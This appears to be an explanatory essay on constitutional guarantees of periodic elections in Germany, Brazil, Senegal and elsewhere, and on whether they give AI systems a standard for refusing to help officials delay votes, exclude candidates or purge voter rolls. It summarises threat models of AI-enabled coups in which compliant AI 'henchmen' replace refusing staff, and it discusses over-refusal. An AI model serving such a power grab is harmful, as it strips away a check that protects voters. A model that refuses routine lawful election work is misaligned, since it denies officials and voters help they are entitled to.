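# Entrenched guarantees of free, periodic elections as grounds for an AI to refuse

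## What is an entrenched guarantee of elections, and why would an AI rely on one?

An entrenched guarantee of elections is a constitutional rule that requires elections at regular intervals and that a legislature cannot change through the ordinary lawmaking process. Ordinary laws usually need a simple majority, but changing an entrenched rule may require a two-thirds vote in parliament, a referendum, the consent of the regions, or some combination of these. Some constitutions contain rules that cannot be amended at all. Lawyers call these unamendable clauses, or eternity clauses, after the German *Ewigkeitsklausel*.

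Elections are a natural candidate for this protection because the winners of the last election are usually best placed to rewrite the rules of the next one. Ginsburg, Huq and Khaitan, in *The Entrenchment of Democracy* (2024), describe constitutional provisions on elections as "metarules", or rules about rules. These provisions settle who fills the main offices of state, how, and when. Because they last, everyday politics can go on without reopening those questions each time.

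Brazil's constitution protects a vote that is direct, secret, universal and periodic, and many other constitutions use some of the same terms. A vote is direct if voters choose the office holder or assembly themselves, with no body of electors in between. It is secret if nobody else can find out how a person voted, which makes it hard to buy votes or punish people for them. Suffrage is universal if all adult citizens have the right to vote, with narrow exceptions set by law. The requirement that elections be periodic protects most against a leader who simply wants to stay in office. It means that elections recur at intervals fixed in advance, so that every term (the period for which voters elect an office holder or assembly) comes to an end.

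Unamendable clauses have become more common. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, reports that 17% of the world's constitutions between 1789 and 1944 had at least one, compared with 27% of those enacted from 1945 to 1988 and 53% of those enacted from 1989 to 2013. These figures count clauses on any subject, including territory, secularism and the republican form of government, so they don't measure how many countries use such clauses to protect elections.

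### How an amendment can be unconstitutional

An unamendable clause needs someone to enforce it. According to Roznai, courts in India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil may strike down an amendment that violates a protected principle, even if the legislature followed the amendment procedure correctly. Scholars call this the doctrine of unconstitutional constitutional amendments.

The name sounds like a contradiction, and Roznai takes the puzzle seriously. The power to amend a constitution seems to be the highest legal power, so it is unclear what could limit it. Also, when two rules of equal rank conflict, the later one normally applies, and an amendment is always later than the text it amends.

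Roznai's answer relies on delegation. The people make a constitution by exercising constituent power, and the constitution gives some body, often parliament, a secondary power to revise it. Because that body's power is delegated, it has to respect any limits the constitution sets. Roznai also thinks some unwritten limits apply, because a body cannot use delegated power to destroy the basis of its own authority. In the German jurist Carl Schmitt's version of this view, an amendment could not abolish the right to vote. A rival school accepts only procedural limits, so an amendment is valid if the amending body followed the procedure. Roznai believes the two positions can be combined, but the Turkish scholar Kemal Gözler disagrees.

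Unwritten limits are more controversial. Macfarlane, writing about Canada, calls India's basic structure doctrine the best-known example. It bars amendments that would change the constitution's identity or basic features, and judges decide what those are. An AI system could use a written clause much more easily than a doctrine whose content depends on a line of judgments, because it can find and quote the clause.

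Roznai (2014) observes that most unamendable clauses forbid amendments on certain subjects but not amendments to the clauses themselves, so in practice they can be amended. A determined majority could therefore repeal the protection first and then change the election rules.

Courts are another weak point. Silvia Suteu, who wrote the chapter on eternity clauses in the volume by Ginsburg and colleagues, recalls that some observers briefly hoped Hungary's Constitutional Court would use the doctrine against the Orbán government's constitutional changes, but the court later lost power. Suteu also doubts that eternity clauses always help democracy. Turkey's Constitutional Court drew on unamendable principles of secularism and territorial integrity when it banned parties, including some with many seats in parliament. Unamendability is therefore a poor test of whether a principle protects voters,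 and an AI that relies on an entrenched provision should rely on one that specifically protects elections.

### Why the question arises for AI

Taking or keeping power illegally has generally required soldiers to follow orders, officials to process the paperwork, and enough of them to keep quiet beforehand. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that if leaders could replace human staff with advanced AI systems loyal only to them, a very small group might seize power, even in an established democracy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise says that traditional coups need many conspirators, while AI-enabled ones may need only a few people with access to highly advanced systems. It adds that the same capabilities could instead wear down an elected government gradually.

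The human check has at least two parts. The first is refusal. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that police, intelligence services and armies can refuse certain orders, as organisations and as individuals, and that a government must avoid antagonising them too much. Automation weakens both restraints. The second part is fear of prison. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, cited in a Lawfare article, called the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates a very powerful check on the executive branch. An AI agent has no innate fear of punishment, and nobody can meaningfully punish it.

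For these reasons, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, worry that government AI agents may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human employees do, unless developers design them not to. They call such agents "AI henchmen". They are mainly concerned with future systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

With elections, though, the problem can arise before such systems exist. Much of the work of delaying a vote or excluding a rival is paperwork, such as drafting the bill, writing the legal opinion and querying the database. A civil servant who objects can stall, resign or call a journalist, but current language models can already produce most of these documents. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems across political regimes, supports this point. It found that the features that enable authoritarianism,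 such as mass data integration, overreliance on automation and gaps in oversight, do not correspond neatly to regime type and do not depend on especially advanced or accurate AI.

The check on a minister has always depended on many people refusing to help at once. One AI model's refusal to draft one bill will rarely stop a minister who has lawyers on staff, and neither will one civil servant's. But if the major AI systems all help, the minister needs to ask fewer people who might refuse.

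### Why an outside standard?

If developers want their models to refuse in some of these cases, the models need a standard for deciding when to do so. That standard can't be the wishes of whoever controls the model, because the worrying case is the one in which that person is the problem. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) compares AI systems with human subordinates, whom we expect to question or override illegal and unethical orders. It accepts that developers can build systems that decline certain commands, but adds that people sometimes disagree about what the limits on following orders should be.

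Law is one way to settle that disagreement without asking a company to write its own political philosophy. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, including core parts of constitutional law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* gives several reasons to prefer law to morality as the standard. Law comes from a small set of authoritative sources, while no written list of moral principles is as widely recognized. Legal prohibitions also tend to be more precise than moral ones, and there is an established process for settling disagreements about what a law means.

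*Position* (2026) explains why another possible standard, local custom, is a bad one. Where bribery is common, a model that adapts to local preferences will come under pressure to help with bribes. The paper proposes a rule-of-law floor, which keeps AI from helping users turn intelligence into arbitrary power, even where local custom tolerates it. The same reasoning would apply in a country where governing parties routinely remove people from the voter list before a close election.

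But "follow the law" is an inadequate rule when the user makes the law. A government with a majority can pass a statute that delays the election, and a model that only checks whether the statute passed properly will then help carry it out. An entrenched guarantee gives the model a standard that the people instructing it cannot change through ordinary legislation. If the clause is unamendable, they are not supposed to be able to change it at all. An official might truthfully tell the model that the bill has the votes and that every step of the procedure is in order, but that would not settle whether the model should help if the bill violates such a guarantee.

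This is a good argument for relying on a fixed reference point, but it leaves open how reliably this one would constrain a model, because constitutional text is short and has to be interpreted. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the choice of interpretive strategy can substantially change what a model does, even when the rule and the scenario stay the same. Two models given the same guarantee of periodic elections and the same request could behave differently because one follows the literal words and the other follows their purpose.

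### Three acts an official might want help with

Postponement means moving an election to a later date than the law had set. For example, an adviser in an interior ministry might ask an AI to draft a bill that moves the general election from October to the following August and keeps current members in office until then. The bill would give the people voting on it ten extra months in power.

Disqualification means barring a person or party from standing for election, whether by court ruling, administrative decision or law. For example, a lawyer at an electoral commission might give an AI a candidate's file and ask it to write a decision rejecting the registration because of a conviction for misusing public funds.

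The remaining act is manipulating the voter roll, the official list of people entitled to vote. An analyst in a registrar's office might ask for a script that compares the roll with a list of people who have moved away and deletes every match by Friday.

Each request in these examples looks like office work, and nobody mentions a coup. Honest governments sometimes have good reasons to make the same requests. Floods sometimes delay elections, some convictions make a person ineligible, and voters die or move house.

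In *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), models refused requests to take power from others more often than other power-related requests. The test counts a response as a refusal only if it contains no significant content that advances the request's goal. By that standard, a model that warns the adviser about democratic norms and then drafts the bill has not refused. The opposite mistake is over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request, and it also harms people. For example, a registrar who cannot get help removing dead people from the list will have a less accurate list.

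### When does a guarantee "clearly forbid" an act?

Three questions help to decide whether a guarantee gives an AI a usable reason to refuse.

An entrenched guarantee may not cover the act an AI is asked to help with. The word "periodic" plainly rules out abolishing elections, but it less clearly rules out holding one election ten months late, since voters would still get to vote and the cycle would continue. A provision that limits constitutional amendments may also not directly restrict an ordinary statute, a decree, or a clerk with access to a database, in which case some other rule has to forbid the act.

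If no lawful act looks the same as the prohibited one, a model can always refuse without wronging anybody. Otherwise, a blanket refusal also blocks the lawful act, which matters more when that act is common. Routine maintenance of voter rolls, for example, is presumably far more common than fraud.

**Can the model tell the two apart from what it is shown?** A court that hears a challenge to a disqualification has evidence, argument from both sides, and time. A model may have only one paragraph and perhaps an attached file, both supplied by the person who wants the document. It can search for the relevant law and ask for the court order, but it often cannot check whether the facts it has been given are true. In the voter roll request, the script that removes people who have really moved could be identical to the one that removes tenants in an opposition district, with the only difference being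 where the list came from.

For an AI's purposes, a guarantee clearly forbids an act if the text covers the act and the AI can either rule out a lawful version or recognise one. This standard is stricter than the one constitutional lawyers use, because a judge with the full record might easily identify a violation that an AI could not identify from the ministry adviser's message alone.

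## What do the guarantees say, and whom do they bind?

Entrenched guarantees of elections differ in what they protect and which officials they bind. A clause that fixes the length of a president's term can settle an argument about postponement but may be useless against a purge of the voter roll. The twelve examples below are grouped by what they protect.

| Kind of protection | Provision | What it covers | What it takes to change it |
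|---|---|---|---|
| General principle | Germany, Articles 20 and 79(3) | Democracy, with public authority coming from the people through elections and other votes | No amendment may affect the principle |
| General principle | Czech Republic, Article 9(2) | The essential requirements of a democratic state under the rule of law | No amendment may change them |
| Qualities of the vote | Brazil, Article 60 | Direct, secret, universal and periodic suffrage | Congress may not debate an amendment tending to abolish it |
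| Qualities of the vote | Portugal, Article 288 | Universal, direct, secret and periodic suffrage, proportional representation, political parties and the right to democratic opposition | Amendments must respect them |
| Qualities of the vote | South Africa, section 1(d) | Universal adult suffrage, a national common voters roll, regular elections and a multi-party system | 75% of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces |
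| Terms of office | Senegal, Article 103 | How voters elect the president, and the length and number of consecutive terms | No amendment |
| Terms of office | Central African Republic, Article 153 of the 2016 constitution (since replaced) | The length and number of presidential terms | No amendment |
| Terms of office | DR Congo, Article 220 | The length and number of presidential terms, universal suffrage and political pluralism | No amendment |
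| Special majority | New Zealand, Electoral Act, section 268 | Parliament's maximum term, the voting age, the method of voting and the drawing of boundaries | 75% of all members of parliament, or a referendum |
| Special majority | Canada, Charter, section 4 | A five-year limit on the life of each legislature | Parliament and two-thirds of the provinces, with half the population |
| Special majority | Israel, Basic Law: The Knesset, section 9A | The length of the Knesset's term | 80 of 120 members |
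| Judge-made limit | India, *Indira Nehru Gandhi v Raj Narain* (1975) | Free and fair elections | Parliament cannot remove them by amendment |

### Principles and lists

Germany's clause is the most famous of these and one of the least specific. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, forbids amendments that affect the principles in Article 20. The drafters were thinking of the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government dismantle the Weimar constitution in a way that looked legal. Thomas Dehler, later the first federal justice minister, wanted the clause to deny a future dictatorship the "mask of legality", though he did not expect it to prevent a dictatorship.

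Article 20 does not fix how often elections take place. Article 39 sets the four-year term of the Bundestag, the lower house, and two-thirds majorities in both chambers can change it. An amendment that abolished elections would clearly violate the eternity clause, while one that lengthened the term to five years probably would not. The limit lies somewhere between the two, but the text gives very little indication of where.

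The Czech clause has the same problem. According to Suteu's chapter in the volume by Ginsburg and colleagues, the Czech Constitutional Court has resisted calls to list everything the clause protects, although it has included the basic principles of election law. In 2009 the court used the clause against an amendment that shortened one parliament's term, which few people could have predicted from the wording.

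A list of qualities is easier to apply. Article 60 of the *Constitution of the Federative Republic of Brazil* (2022), the Federal Supreme Court's English edition, bars Congress from deliberating on any amendment with "the tendency towards abolishing" the direct, secret, universal and periodic vote. So the prohibition applies before anyone votes on the proposal. It also seems to cover amendments that fall short of abolition, though judges have to decide how far short. But the list doesn't mention who may stand for office, how long a term lasts or how officials should keep the voter roll.

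Portugal's list fills one of those gaps by adding political parties and the right to democratic opposition, which makes it more useful against the exclusion of rivals. Portugal also illustrates Roznai's point that most unamendable clauses don't protect themselves from amendment. Its original 1976 list included collective ownership of the main means of production. Politicians later came to see this as an obstacle and amended the list in 1989.

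South Africa's constitution is unusual in mentioning the voter roll. The word "common" in section 1(d) matters because earlier governments had registered voters separately by race. The provision can be amended, but only by a very large majority.

### Fixed terms

Clauses about terms of office are the most precise, because anyone can check them against dates. Article 103 of Senegal's constitution, as ISS Africa quotes it in *Senegal*, bars revision of "the duration and number of consecutive terms of office of the President". If an official asks an AI to draft an amendment that keeps the president in office for another ten months, the AI can compare the request directly with the article.

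Because the article is so precise, it protects only what it names. Senegal's clause covers the president but not the National Assembly. The Central African Republic's 2016 constitution had the same gap. Sonia Vohito's *COVID-19 and Unamendable Limits on Duration of Presidential and Legislative Terms* (2020) describes how the country's Constitutional Court filled it when legislators tried to provide for term extensions during the pandemic. The court conceded that the constitution did not specifically prohibit amendments extending the Assembly's term, but held that its "consensual spirit" prevented legislators from extending their own term without first consulting the people widely. A model that relied only on the list in Article 153 would have wrongly concluded that they could do so without that consultation.

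The court also implied that voters could change even the unamendable provisions by referendum, and Vohito warned that this exception invited abuse. In 2023 a referendum replaced the whole constitution with one with seven-year presidential terms and no term limits. Anyone relying on one of these clauses therefore has to check that it is still in force. A language model's training data may include many documents about the 2016 text and few about its replacement.

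Replacing the constitution is a familiar way around a term limit. The law professors Dixon and Landau find that presidents have escaped permanent bans on re-election through amendments, new constitutions and manipulation of the courts. They argue that a ban on consecutive terms often works better than a permanent one, because a president who may return later has less reason to fight the rule. If they are right, the word "consecutive" in Senegal's clause could be a strength, even though it makes the written limit weaker.

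Roznai's counts of unamendable clauses don't single out elections. On term limits, *Holding the Line*, from the American nonprofit National Democratic Institute, reports that 43 of the 45 African countries with executive presidents adopted them in their constitutions, all but The Gambia and South Sudan. That figure includes limits that a legislature could amend in the usual way. The African Network of Constitutional Lawyers lists several ways to protect term limits besides making them unamendable. One is to bar incumbents from benefiting when a limit changes, which removes much of their temptation to change it but still lets the country revise its rules.

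### Special majorities and judge-made limits

Some countries protect elections only by requiring more votes than usual. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* explains that in Israel a simple majority can pass even a Basic Law, the nearest Israeli equivalent to a constitutional provision. Extending the Knesset's own term requires more than a simple majority. New Zealand's section 268 requires 75% of all members, or a referendum, to change a short list of electoral rules. Section 268 is not on that list, so a simple majority could in theory repeal it and then change those rules.

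Section 4 of the Charter, the part of Canada's constitution that protects rights, limits each term of the House of Commons and the provincial legislatures to five years. A term may be extended only in time of real or apprehended war, invasion or insurrection, and only if no more than a third of the members vote against it. The notwithstanding clause lets Canadian legislatures temporarily override some Charter rights, but not the right to vote or the five-year limit.

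A special majority can fail as a safeguard because a government may be able to manufacture one. In the 1950s, South Africa's constitution required two-thirds of both houses, sitting together, to remove voters in the Cape from the common roll because of race. The government first tried to remove voters it classified as Coloured by ordinary legislation, and the courts struck the law down. It then enlarged the Senate, filled it with supporters and obtained its two-thirds. The courts accepted the result. Each step was backed by a vote, so a model that checked only the final count would not have detected the problem.

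Judges can also create protection where the text has none. In 1975 an Indian high court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament for breaches of election law. Parliament responded by amending the constitution to declare her election valid and take such disputes away from the courts. In *Indira Nehru Gandhi v Raj Narain*, the Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment, and Justice H. R. Khanna treated free and fair elections as part of the constitution's basic structure.

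But Gandhi kept the seat because Parliament had also rewritten the election statutes retroactively, and the court upheld those changes. Several judges reasoned that the basic structure doctrine limits constitutional amendments but not ordinary laws.

### Limits on amendments and limits on everyone else

The Indian judges' distinction matters for an AI because many of the famous clauses restrain only people amending the constitution. In Brazil, an ordinary bill or decree that moved the general election to August would not be a "proposal of Constitutional Amendment", so Article 60 would not apply to it directly.

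Other provisions might, and Brazil has many of them. Article 62 of the constitution bars the president from using provisional decrees, which have the force of law before Congress votes on them, to regulate political rights, parties or elections. Article 68 bars Congress from delegating legislation on electoral rights to the president. Article 16 prevents a law that changes electoral procedure from applying to an election held within a year of the law taking effect. Articles 77 and 82 set the presidential election in October and the term at four years, so an ordinary statute that moved the vote to August would contradict the text.

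Other articles deal with individual voters and candidates. Article 15 allows the loss or suspension of political rights only on listed grounds, such as a final criminal conviction, the cancellation of naturalization or serious misconduct in public office. That list gives an official no basis for removing voters from the rolls because they support the opposition. Article 14 sets the conditions for standing and lets Congress add grounds of ineligibility to protect honest administration and fair elections. An AI can't rely on Article 14 alone to judge a request to disqualify a candidate, because the decisive rule may be in a statute.

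These provisions apply most often in practice, but they are weaker than Article 60 in that three-fifths of each house, voting in two rounds, can amend most of them. If Congress tried to lengthen the president's term this way, the question would again be whether the amendment tended to abolish the periodic vote.

Elsewhere, a single guarantee may bind officials as well as legislators. Section 2 of South Africa's constitution makes any law or conduct inconsistent with the constitution invalid. "Conduct" includes what a clerk does with a database, so the common voters roll in section 1(d) is protected against officials too. In Germany, Article 79(3) protects the principles of Article 20 from amendment, and Article 20 itself requires the legislature to follow the constitution and the executive to follow the law.

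Courts do not always separate these roles. When the German Constitutional Court banned two parties in the 1950s, it relied on a separate article about parties, not the eternity clause. Turkey's court did rely on unamendable principles when it banned parties. Senegal's Constitutional Council annulled both a law and a decree when it rejected the postponement of the 2024 presidential election.

In a very early protection for regular elections, New Jersey's constitution of 1776 required every legislator to swear not to assent to any law, vote or proceeding that would repeal annual elections. The oath bound each legislator personally, and it covered ordinary laws. A model trained to refuse certain requests would resemble those legislators more than a court reviewing an amendment.

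Constitutional guarantees of elections mostly bind the state, and a company does not violate Article 60 of Brazil's constitution when its model drafts a document. The guarantee matters even if it does not bind the AI, because it limits what the official who wants the document may lawfully do with it.

### Article 25 of the International Covenant

More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. Article 25 gives every citizen the right, without unreasonable restrictions, "to vote and to be elected at genuine periodic elections". It also requires universal and equal suffrage and a secret ballot. Unlike most of the national clauses, Article 25 protects candidates in the same sentence as voters.

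The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained the article in its General Comment 25 of 1996. It requires elections at intervals that are "not unduly long" and that keep the government's authority based on the will of the voters. States must justify restrictions on candidacy by objective and reasonable criteria, and they may not exclude people for their political opinions. Where voters must register, states should make registration easier and not obstruct it. They should also have criminal laws against abusive interference with registration and enforce them strictly.

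The General Comment addresses all three acts, which most constitutional clauses do not, but much depends on how words like "unduly" and "reasonable" are interpreted. A ten-month delay is not obviously an unduly long interval, and a court might need weeks of evidence to decide whether a ban on a candidate is reasonable. The Committee also objects to party membership requirements that limit candidacy unreasonably. Brazil's Article 14 requires candidates to belong to a party, and a model could not tell from the General Comment alone whether that requirement is unreasonable.

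The Covenant binds the whole state, including its parliament, ministries and local officials. Under the law of treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, so a constitutional amendment that is valid at home may still violate Article 25. The Covenant has no withdrawal clause, and in 1997, after North Korea tried to leave, the Committee took the position that states cannot withdraw.

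That makes Article 25 hard for any one government to rewrite, but its legal force has limits. Article 4 lets states suspend some rights, including the right to vote, during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. General comments influence lawyers but do not formally bind states. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. In many countries that have ratified it, judges can apply the treaty only if parliament has written it into domestic law, so an official there might truthfully tell a model that no local court could use Article 25 to stop the bill.

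## What does Brazil's protection of the periodic vote forbid in practice?

Article 60 of Brazil's constitution bans amendments "tending to abolish" the direct, secret, universal and periodic vote. Brazilian lawyers call this ban a *cláusula pétrea*, a clause set in stone. Brazil's disputes about delayed elections, excluded candidates and cancelled voter registrations give some idea of what the clause does in practice.

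### How much weakening counts as abolition?

The Portuguese phrase *tendente a abolir* is translated into English as either "the tendency towards abolishing" or "aimed at abolishing". The second translation suggests that motive matters, but Brazilian lawyers mostly argue about how much an amendment may weaken a protected principle. Some think the clause bars any weakening, while others think it bars only an amendment that would destroy the principle.

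Rosa (2018), in *Parâmetros de interpretação das limitações materiais ao poder de reforma da Constituição*, a master's thesis at the University of São Paulo, explains that people who read the clause broadly rely on the word "tending". The Supreme Court did so in 1993 in ADI 926, a case about the rule that the federal government, the states and the municipalities may not tax one another. Justice Carlos Velloso wrote that an amendment suspending the rule would weaken the federation and therefore tend to abolish it. The full court agreed.

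Rosa thinks this gets the grammar wrong. The clause is addressed to Congress and applies while an amendment is still a proposal. A proposal has not abolished anything yet, so the drafters had to write "tending to". On this view, that phrase concerns when the ban applies, while "abolish" sets how much damage an amendment must do. Rosa accepts that an amendment can abolish a principle without expressly deleting it, if it leaves an institution unrecognisable. For example, Congress could move even important powers from the states to the federal government, but it could not end the states' ability to organise themselves.

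Branco (2022), in the Brazilian legal encyclopedia entry *Cláusulas pétreas*, takes a position between these two, in which Congress may revise the rules around a protected institution as long as it leaves the essential core alone. Branco quotes Justice Sepúlveda Pertence, who wrote in another Supreme Court case that the clause does not freeze the literal wording of the original constitution. On this view, Congress could not let a body of delegates choose the president or take the vote away from people who cannot read. "Periodic" means elections must come at reasonable intervals.

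The essential core is probably the most useful of these ideas, but it is vague. Rosa accepts it as a starting point but warns that judges can use it as an excuse to widen or narrow the core to suit current politics. The court has at times ruled on matters far from the core. It once struck down part of an amendment on debts that courts had ordered the government to pay, partly because the amendment used an interest rate that did not keep up with inflation.

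All three readings forbid an amendment that abolishes elections. They differ on requests an AI is more likely to see, such as drafting an amendment that lengthens terms from four years to five. A model that followed Velloso's reasoning might refuse to draft much ordinary constitutional reform, while one that followed Rosa's would help with nearly all of it, including some changes that the court might later strike down.

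### Printed votes and secrecy

Brazilians vote on electronic machines, and Congress has more than once ordered the machines to print a paper record too. A 2009 law would have required each machine, starting with the 2014 elections, to print a unique number that identified the vote and was linked to a digital signature. The Supreme Court suspended the rule in 2011. Congresso em Foco's *STF considera voto impresso inconstitucional* reports that the court later found unanimously, in ADI 4543, that the rule violated the secrecy of the vote.

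Congress then passed a new version over the president's veto. This time the voter would check and confirm the printed record, which would then drop into a sealed box for officials to compare with the electronic count. According to Congresso em Foco's *Ameaça ao sigilo do voto*, the electoral court had planned to buy printers for 30,000 machines, about 5% of the total, for around 60 million reais. The Supreme Court blocked the plan in an interim ruling by eight votes to two. Justice Gilmar Mendes voted to keep the printed record and let the electoral authorities introduce it as money allowed. But in September 2020 he wrote the lead opinion against it in ADI 5889, the court's unanimous final decision. He argued that a printer attached to the machine would have to be tamper-proof, or it would help people commit fraud and find out how others had voted.

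Both of these were ordinary laws, and Rosa points out that an ordinary law faces a stricter test than an amendment. A law must respect every constitutional rule about the vote, while an amendment may change those rules as long as it does not abolish the principle behind them. The court could therefore strike down the printing laws without deciding whether they tended to abolish that principle. If Congress ordered printed records by constitutional amendment, the court would have to answer that harder question, and someone who shares Rosa's view could reasonably say that a paper slip in a sealed box leaves the secret ballot in place.

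Barreira (2017), in *A legitimidade democrática das cláusulas pétreas*, uses the first printing case to ask whether courts should be the guardians of unamendable clauses, and stresses how hard it is to trust them with that role. The doubt is fair here, because people who want printed records usually say they want to make fraud easier to detect, and plenty of democracies vote entirely on paper. An AI asked to draft a printed-vote bill for a Brazilian legislator should not treat the request as an attack on elections, but it should mention the two rulings, because the bill would probably fail in court.

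### Moving an election and lengthening a term

Brazilian politicians have often proposed holding all elections on the same day. Brazil currently votes every two years, alternating between municipal elections and those for president, governors and legislatures. Aligning the two cycles would require lengthening or shortening some officials' terms, and incumbents tend to prefer longer terms.

In 1957, under a previous constitution, the Supreme Court dealt with a case in which the legislature of the state of Goiás had extended the terms of elected officials, including the governor. Cleve and Urtado (2024), in *Transição política, controle parlamentar e Suprema Corte na história constitucional brasileira*, quote the opinion of Justice Cândido Mota Filho, who held that an elected official's mandate is defined by its length. If a legislature adds a year to a governor's term, the governor holds office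 for that year by the legislature's choice rather than the voters'. Mota Filho concluded that the extension had turned a direct election into an indirect one.

In 1980, near the end of the military dictatorship, Congress extended the terms of municipal officials and so postponed the elections due that November. The government argued that the country's parties were still reorganising after the two-party system ended, that the legal deadlines were running out, and that local and general elections should coincide in 1982. The constitution then in force already barred amendments "tending to abolish" the federation or the republic, but it did not mention the periodic vote. Two opposition senators, Antônio Mendes Canale and the future president Itamar Franco, said that the proposal violated this clause and that Congress could not even debate it.

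They lost in committee and went to the Supreme Court, where they claimed a right not to be made to deliberate. The judge in charge of the case refused to suspend the process while the case was pending. Congress passed the amendment in the first week of September, and mayors and councillors elected in 1976 stayed in office until 31 January 1983. When the full court took up the case, two judges said there was no longer anything to stop, and two others rejected the claim. Justice Moreira Alves, however, reasoned that if the constitution forbids deliberating on a proposal, the violation begins when Congress starts work on it, so the court can step in before the vote.

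Cleve and Urtado report that the court later adopted this view. Today a member of Congress can ask the court to protect them from having to consider a forbidden amendment. Other challengers have to wait until Congress has enacted it. Rosa cites a 1991 ruling, in a case about a proposed referendum on the death penalty, in which the court refused to review a proposal in the abstract before enactment. Because the ban begins at deliberation, drafting a forbidden amendment does not violate Article 60, with or without an AI's help.

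The present constitution added the periodic vote to the clause in 1988. The next serious test of its timing came with the pandemic, when municipal elections were due in October 2020. Some politicians proposed keeping mayors and councillors in office until 2022, citing the disease and the cost of a separate election. The CNPG, a national council of chief prosecutors, replied in its *Nota Técnica n. 10/2020* (2020) that Article 29 of the constitution rigidly fixes the date of municipal elections, the length of terms and the day on which mayors take office. In *Adiar ou não as eleições municipais em razão da pandemia*, Barbosa Filho, Couto and Paula Filho (2020) sought a compromise that would protect public health and keep the election legitimate. Joelson José da Silva described another option, holding the vote later in 2020 so that nobody's term had to change. Meanwhile, the Supreme Court declined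 to suspend for 30 days the deadlines for candidates to join a party or leave public jobs.

Congress moved the elections by a few weeks through a constitutional amendment but did not change the terms of office. Voters still chose their mayors in the year they had expected to. It is hard to see how this could tend to abolish the periodic vote under any of the readings.

The longer extension returned in 2025 as part of a different reform. A proposed amendment, PEC 12/2022, would stop presidents, governors and mayors from running for immediate re-election and lengthen their terms from four years to five. *Parecer* (Castro, 2025), Senator Marcelo Castro's opinion for the Senate's constitutional committee, added five-year terms for legislators and a single election day for every office from 2034. To line up the dates, mayors and councillors elected in 2028 would serve six years, and senators elected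 in 2030 would serve nine.

Senator Rogério Marinho's *Emenda nº 2* would have made the change sooner, by giving six-year terms to the mayors and councillors already elected in 2024 and holding no municipal elections in 2028. The accompanying justification cites savings and George Washington's decision to step down as an example of republican restraint, but gives no reason why officials elected for four years should serve six.

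Castro kept the slower timetable and did not adopt the extension for sitting officials. The opinion addresses the unamendable clause in half a sentence, stating without reasons that the proposal does not threaten the periodic vote. *Avança PEC contra reeleição* (Medeiros and Lima, 2025) reported that the committee approved the text and sent it to the full Senate with a request for urgency. The Senate's record (Senado Federal, 2022) still listed the proposal as pending in August 2026.

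Castro's and Marinho's plans both include a six-year municipal term, which might be a reasonable interval in Branco's sense, so the word "periodic" does not distinguish them very well. Mota Filho's argument from 1957 distinguishes them easily. Under Castro's plan, people voting in 2028 would know they were choosing a mayor for six years. Under Marinho's, Congress would have added two years to the four-year term people had voted for in 2024.

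An AI could make this check from the draft alone by comparing when the officials were elected with when the new term length takes effect. The legal support for this check is decent but incomplete, because Mota Filho was writing about a state legislature, which had less authority than Congress has when it amends the constitution, and because the 1980 extension passed.

### Candidates and the voter roll

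The clause does not mention standing for office, so a lawyer who wants to protect candidates has to rely on another item on the same list, "individual rights and guarantees". Some scholars, including Oscar Vilhena Vieira and Ingo Sarlet, read this item broadly enough to include political rights. Rosa objects that the drafters would not have needed to list the vote separately if "individual rights" already included every political right. On Rosa's reading, a constitutional amendment that narrowed the right to run for office might not violate the clause, provided voters still had a real choice.

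Most exclusions do not need a constitutional amendment. Brazil's Clean Record Law bars some people from standing for election for eight years. *CCJ do Senado adia análise de novo Código Eleitoral* (León, 2025) lists this period among the subjects of a draft electoral code of almost 900 articles that would merge seven existing laws. The code would be a supplementary law, which needs the votes of more than half of all members in each house. A governing coalition with that many votes could lengthen or shorten the period without amending the constitution.

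Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had already served two terms as president, could not run in 2018, and Jair Bolsonaro, who won that election, later became ineligible too. Supporters of each man regard his exclusion as political. The periodic vote clause in Article 60 cannot settle either dispute, because Brazil held its elections on time, the ballot was secret, and the constitution did not change. Whether the exclusions were fair depends on the evidence, the procedure and the statute, so Article 60 would be the wrong provision for an AI to cite in refusing to help a lawyer with one of these cases.

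Even an actual amendment about candidates can be hard to judge. During the debate on PEC 12/2022, one senator proposed a maximum age of 80 for presidential candidates. Lula was president again by then and turned 80 in October 2025, so the exact wording could have decided whether he could run in 2026, even though the rule looks neutral and reflects a concern about elderly leaders that is common in many countries. Castro recommended rejecting it because senators had not discussed it enough, and did not suggest that it was unconstitutional.

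The clause gives more guidance on who can vote, because it protects a universal vote. Branco takes this to mean that everyone the constitution gave the vote to in 1988 must keep it. If an official asked an AI to draft an amendment taking the vote away from people who cannot read, the AI could cite the clause with some confidence as grounds for refusing.

Officials can also keep people from voting without formally taking away their right to vote. In 2018, for example, Brazil cancelled the registrations of voters who had missed a compulsory biometric enrolment, in which officials collect data such as fingerprints. Without a valid registration, a person cannot vote on election day. The purpose may be good, since biometric records make it harder to register twice, but poor or rural voters may find it harder to get to an appointment and so be more likely to lose their registrations.

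A cancellation of this kind is an administrative act, so the ban on amendments does not apply to it, but the principle of universal suffrage and other parts of the constitution are relevant. In the English text from Brazil's Federal Supreme Court, Article 5 lets people see and correct what government databases hold about them, through a remedy called *habeas data*. It also forbids any law that would stop the courts from hearing a claim that someone's rights are under threat. These remedies help a voter who learns of the cancellation in time, but an AI can't use them to judge whether a particular list of names was drawn up honestly.

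### The plan to overturn the 2022 election

The most serious recent threat to a Brazilian election was the plan to overturn Bolsonaro's defeat in the 2022 presidential election. The plan relied on a draft emergency decree and did not involve an amendment either. It led to convictions in 2025.

The best-known part of Article 60 therefore had no proposal to block. A more relevant part forbids any amendment of the constitution during a state of defence or a state of siege, the two emergency regimes that a president can decree. This prevents a government from declaring an emergency and using it to rewrite the constitution, but it does not prevent the declaration itself.

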